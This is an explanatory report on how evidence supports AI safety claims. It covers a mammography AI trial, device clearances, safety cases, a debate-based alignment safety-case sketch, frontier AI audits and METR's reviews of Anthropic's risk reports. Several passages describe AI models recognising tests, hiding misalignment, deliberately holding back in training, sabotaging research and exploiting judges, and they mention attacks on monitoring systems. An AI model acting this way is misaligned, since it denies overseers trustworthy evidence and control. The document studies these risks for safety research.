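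| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65–1.18) |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial aimed to show that AI was not much worse, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The data ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so the AI narrowly passed. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, so it would have been useful even if the rates had been equal.

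The improvement in detection is harder to interpret. Applying the rates to the group sizes that The ASCO Post gives in *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* yields about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The detection shares then imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers at screening, but the women in that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that would have appeared after follow-up ended, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Others may be growths that would never have caused illness. The trial has not shown how many are of each kind, or whether AI reduced deaths.

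Even so, this is far stronger evidence than a clearance, because it measures what happened when radiologists used the product on ordinary patients, against a fair comparison. It applies most directly to the version tested, in a programme where two radiologists normally read each image. In American clinics, only one radiologist usually reads each image, so results there could differ.

### Clearances that lapse

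Lee and colleagues propose either requiring a prospective study before clearance or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages: tests on varied existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a later trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes important to patients.

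The objection is that such rules would delay useful tools. The Swedish results appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled, whereas a 510(k) review typically takes five months. If the 12% reduction in interval cancers is real, each year of delay would mean about 200 more of these cancers in a programme that screens a million women a year. Trials are also expensive for small companies, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the version under test may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

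A clearance that expires largely avoids the delay, because the maker can sell the device while collecting data. But it would do little about the early recalls that prompted the idea. In Lee and colleagues' survival curve, about four fifths of the devices recalled within five years had their first recall in the first three, so a three-year clearance would expire after most of those first recalls. Only testing before sale could prevent them. The stronger reason for an expiry date is to find products that perform poorly without ever malfunctioning.

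The required study also has to suit the product. If one patient in five would otherwise die, as in some intensive-care units, a trial of 2,000 patients has about a 64% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. In breast screening, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers. Researchers would need about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction in these cancers. Requiring proof of better outcomes from every device would therefore exclude some good ones because the outcome is rare. For screening software, a regulator could instead require evidence that the product is not much worse than current practice, which is what the Swedish trial tested.

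Regulators would also have to decide what happens to devices that were cleared using a predicate whose own clearance later lapsed. More than half of the predicates in the 2024 group were under three years old, so a product could lose its clearance after other makers had already used it as a predicate. Unless regulators reviewed those clearances too, the unconfirmed product would leave the market while its equivalents stayed on sale.

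## Safety cases and outside audits

Test results, proofs, development records and clinical trials each support a different claim. To work out what they establish together, engineers in many industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, health services and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it.

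### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has one top claim, about one system in one setting. Its writers split this claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. At every step they give an argument for why the evidence supports the sub-claim, or why the sub-claims together are enough for the claim above them. They also state their assumptions and list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail even if the evidence is correct.

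Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft summaries of patients' records for doctors to correct and sign. The top claim of the safety case is that fewer than 2 in 10,000 signed summaries will contain a serious error, meaning a departure from the record that could harm the patient.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lists of drugs and allergies match the record | A program compares every draft with the hospital's database | The database is complete | A drug appears only in a scanned letter |
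| At most 1 draft in 1,000 has a serious error elsewhere | Specialists find none in 3,000 drafts | They notice every serious error | An invented detail looks plausible |
| Doctors miss at most 16% of serious errors | Doctors miss 10 of 100 errors planted in drafts | Real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones | Doctors read less carefully after months of good drafts |
| The model and the mix of patients stay the same | Version records and monthly statistics | Any change shows up in them | The supplier updates the model without notice |

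The 1 in 1,000 and the 16% are 95% upper bounds from the two samples. The program removes errors in the lists, and any other error reaches a signed summary only if the model makes it and the doctor misses it. The rate is therefore at most 0.1% × 16%, or 1.6 in 10,000, which is below the limit. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%.

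The case can fail even if the hospital recorded every result correctly. If the specialists notice only half of the serious errors, the bound on bad drafts doubles and the result rises to 3.2 in 10,000. The hospital could address this defeater by planting errors in the specialists' sample too and counting how many they find. A harder defeater to address is that the model's own errors may be more plausible than planted ones. If doctors miss half of the model's errors, the result is 5 in 10,000.

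The writers also have to argue that the four sub-claims are enough. If a clerk files a correct summary under the wrong patient's name, the patient can be harmed even though all four are true. If the model were an agent that might try to pass its tests, the case would need another sub-claim, that the model behaves in use as it did in testing.

### Findings that fail for the same reason

When several findings support the same claim, their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong together. Suppose the odds that a model is safe start at 1 to 10, and the model passes three tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If the tests are independent, the ratios multiply to 1,000 and the odds become 100 to 1. If an unsafe model that passes one test always passes the others for the same reason, the three passes count as one and the odds become 1 to 1.

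Most real cases lie in between. The table assumes that safe models always pass and that each test on its own lets through 10% of unsafe models. Some unsafe models pass all three tests for a shared reason, such as recognising that they are being tested. The rest pass or fail each test independently.

| Unsafe models that pass all three for a shared reason | Likelihood ratio of three passes | Odds of safety | Probability of safety |
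|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 93 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 5% | 20 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If 1% of unsafe models can recognise every test of this kind, most of the benefit of using three tests is lost, and the likelihood ratio can never exceed 100, however many tests are added. A fourth test would raise it only from 93 to 99. A different kind of finding with a ratio of 3 would raise it to about 280, provided that recognising tests does not help a model produce that finding.

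Dependence has the opposite effect on sub-claims that must all be true. If each of four sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 81% if they are independent and 95% if they can only fail together.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of the structure of a safety case, with numbered claims, sub-claims and limitations. In one claim, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. The four supporting sub-claims concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, these models' own training, and the company's alignment assessment. Two of them describe the misalignment as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how much support they provide together.

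Experience with earlier models and the assessment of a new one would add little to each other if models can hide misalignment from testers. The earlier models could have hidden it too, so both kinds of evidence would be misleading for the same reason. Evidence about how training works is more useful here because it depends less on how a model behaves in tests. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

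### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what developers would have to show for a system slightly better than people at AI research. Marie Buhl and three colleagues at UK AISI imagine a company running the system as an agent in an offline data centre. The system works for about 12 hours on a question that would take people one to two weeks, then returns a paper, and the company resets the data centre. They focus mainly on the danger of research sabotage, such as faked data or a deliberately misleading experiment.

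The company trains the agent with prover-estimator debate, the protocol described in an earlier section. The argument then has four main claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that efficient winning strategies exist, and signs that further training brings little gain | A way to show that the agent has not held back |
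| An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases | A proof that debate reproduces a full review, and trials of human judges | Evidence of stability, and a limit on systematic human error |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on debates about the agent's real work | A method for settings where even a few errors would be disastrous |
| Errors at that rate cannot add up to unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance that the agent cannot coordinate its errors |

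The biggest gap under the first claim concerns exploration hacking, in which an agent avoids trying a strong argument in training so that training never reinforces it. Its scores would then level off as if it had learned to play well. One proposed check is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

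To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare the agent's answers with those of a hypothetical full review, which would follow every argument and counterargument and put every final question to a human judge. They can't compare the answers with the truth, because the company wants answers it doesn't already have. Their approach requires a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full review, and separate evidence that the review would be right. The review could be wrong if, for example, a debater used a term in different senses in different branches of the argument, because a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. For the stability assumption, which earlier sections explained, Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence blank.

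The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, errs in 0.1% of them, and would need ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. It then averages one bad action per run. If errors occur at random, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But the average is the same if one run in ten contains ten bad actions and the others contain none. Resetting the data centre does not by itself prevent this clustering, because an agent could choose at random which runs to sabotage without remembering the earlier ones.

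The company would also have a checker model debate each finished paper several times, and would accept the paper only if it survived every debate. However, repeating the debates does little against mistakes that the human judges make consistently.

Buhl and colleagues write that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They suggest combining it with independent arguments, such as tests that tempt the agent to misbehave or evidence from the model's internals, so that the combined case could be respectable even if each part has flaws. Google DeepMind's later experiments with debate training bear only slightly on the first two claims, because they covered only competition mathematics and the critic sometimes exploited the judge.

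### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Proposals for safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, began to appear in 2024. Clymer and colleagues described how the arguments would have to change as models improve. A developer can first argue that a model is unable to cause a disaster, then that safeguards would stop it from causing one, and finally that it is trustworthy. Other researchers wrote templates for particular arguments, such as the argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to producing similar documents.

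Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, object that most of this work uses the method's name but leaves out much of its substance. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and revise it until the system goes out of service. The frontier AI proposals are mostly about the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the argument that an engine is safe.

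Feakins and colleagues also find technical faults. One template places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Another paper implies that a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems, whereas Feakins and colleagues think it may matter more as systems become more capable and opaque. Their broadest objection is that supporters justify using safety cases by citing the method's record in nuclear power and aviation, but that record doesn't support a version that omits the methods behind it.

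The criticism applies less to some proposals than to others. In the debate sketch, the training method is the central evidence, and training and checking continue while the agent is in use. Anthropic's August report also has sections on how the company trained its models and reviewed them before internal deployment. Starting a safety case on the first day of training would not solve the hardest problem, either. Engineers can measure how the metal in an aircraft engine fatigues, but developers have no comparable measurement of how a choice in training affects the chance that a model will deceive them.

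Other critics worry that a developer who has to argue for safety will look for reasons to believe in it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could stop testing once it had a single convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections apply to safety cases done badly. A good case collects evidence about risks throughout development, and British military practice, which Bowen and colleagues cite, requires reviews until a system goes out of service. But safety engineers have a name for bad cases, "paper safety", so other industries' long experience has not eliminated them.

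In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic reached a sound conclusion but supported it poorly. It argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a no.

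METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That evidence could not have justified the release when Anthropic made the decision. An error in the company's favour may be unintentional, but an outsider with no stake in the answer is more likely to look for one.

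One proposed remedy is a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing one alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the idea. Feakins and colleagues respond that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. As in the debate experiments, an opposing argument would probably help only readers who check its objections themselves.

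Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support current talk of verifying and auditing. Companies do not make standardised claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. The August report is more structured than Cotra's description suggests, but nobody has an agreed test for whether a danger is "somewhat unlikely". A safety case at least makes such a judgement visible, so readers can dispute it.

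### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a safety case also need to know whether the company left anything out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentator calls the August report a moderately positive update, assuming Anthropic is not silently omitting the worst. An auditor with access to the company's records can examine that assumption.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

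| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Can it rule out serious deception by the company? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, mainly about one system | No | The starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less trust in company statements; risks across the company | No | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
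| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions; the full range of systems, processes and risks | No | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions, with the same broad scope | Yes | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

AAL-1, the recommended minimum, corresponds to the best current practice, so to meet it other developers would have to become as open as the most open ones are now. It still leaves a large gap, because a company could mislead the auditor by supplying selected test results or not mentioning a dangerous model. Even at AAL-2, the auditor has to take some of the company's statements on trust. An audit at either level is therefore better evidence against honest mistakes than against fraud.

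Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can do damage inside a company without being released, and thieves might steal it. Auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

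Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes a model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat it as expired when one of them fails. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, monitor fast-changing systems automatically, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or serious incident.

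The proposal's many contributors include three METR employees and staff of companies that insure AI or test products. These organizations might all gain work if more developers commissioned audits, which is a reason to check the argument carefully, though the contributors also include academics and independent researchers with less to gain.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

METR has since used such access to audit part of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR read the private version of the report, which is fuller than the public one, along with extensive internal data.

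*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR received more access than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

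METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

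The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, so nobody could call it false, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company felt. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omissions, so this is a good example of an error that takes an audit to catch.

More measurement would not easily have settled the matter. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were by then improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1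 to 2.9.

The answer depends on who bears the burden of proof, because METR could not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold and Anthropic could not show that it had not. An early warning is useful only if it comes before anyone is certain, so the burden should fall on the company. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models.

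Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's publications, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted information. In the companion study, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Brinsa quotes METR's comment that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

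For those readers, the evidence is METR's verdict, and its strength depends on how reliable METR is. If an auditor endorses 90% of sound conclusions and 10% of unsound ones, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 9, even if the underlying data would have a ratio of 1,000 for anyone allowed to see them. METR's account suggests that the data in this case were less decisive than that, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

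Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the assessment. Mowshowitz also proposes that the US Congress demand the full version. Brundage and colleagues also favour two versions, and would give the complete one to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. A second group of experts could then check the auditor's reasoning without revealing the company's secrets to competitors.

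On research speed, METR's access resembled AAL-2, because METR saw much non-public information and could compare it with Anthropic's public claims. A full AAL-2 audit of the company would also have covered risks such as misuse and theft. METR could not have ruled out deception, because Anthropic chose which requests to grant. METR published its verdict almost four months after 15 July, when it had already evaluated a newer model.

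### Independence and who pays

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic vary considerably. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had API access to the model and some information from the company.

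| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal report only | Could veto or redact the review |
| Review of the research section, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.2, November | The model and some company information | Could review and edit the summary, with METR's final approval |

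A company's right to veto publication of a review weakens the evidence even if the company never uses it. If a company would block half of all critical reviews and no favourable ones, readers should expect to see too many favourable reviews, and they cannot count the blocked ones. The right to redact facts is less damaging when the auditor can report each important redaction, because readers then know where the gaps are. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR was able to state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

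Auditors can also rely less on company statements by testing systems themselves. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 in which staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A document review might have confirmed that the monitoring existed without showing how to get past it.

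In financial auditing, the company being audited usually pays the auditor, who may fear losing a client. METR avoids the most direct form of this conflict. It evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. But the companies METR assesses also give it free access to their models. If its relationship with a developer deteriorated, METR could lose access it needs for its work, even if it lost no money.

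Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has begun to receive the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Wider access makes it harder to hide things from evaluators, but people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

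Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access, because every auditor is another place secrets can leak from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either. Better security at auditors would weaken the case for secrecy, but it would not give auditors a right to access. Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies can demand data and tests from the makers of the systems they assess, whereas METR sees what its agreements with companies allow.
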